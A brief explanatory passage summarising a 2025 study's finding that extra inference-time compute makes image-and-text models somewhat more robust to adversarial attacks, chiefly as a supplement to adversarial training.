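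Compute can also be used at inference, when a model answers, instead of in training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference compute makes models that process images and text more robust, but only if the attacked inputs resemble their training data closely enough. A model with only light adversarial training gained little under strong attacks. Extra inference compute therefore seems to supplement adversarial training more than replace it.
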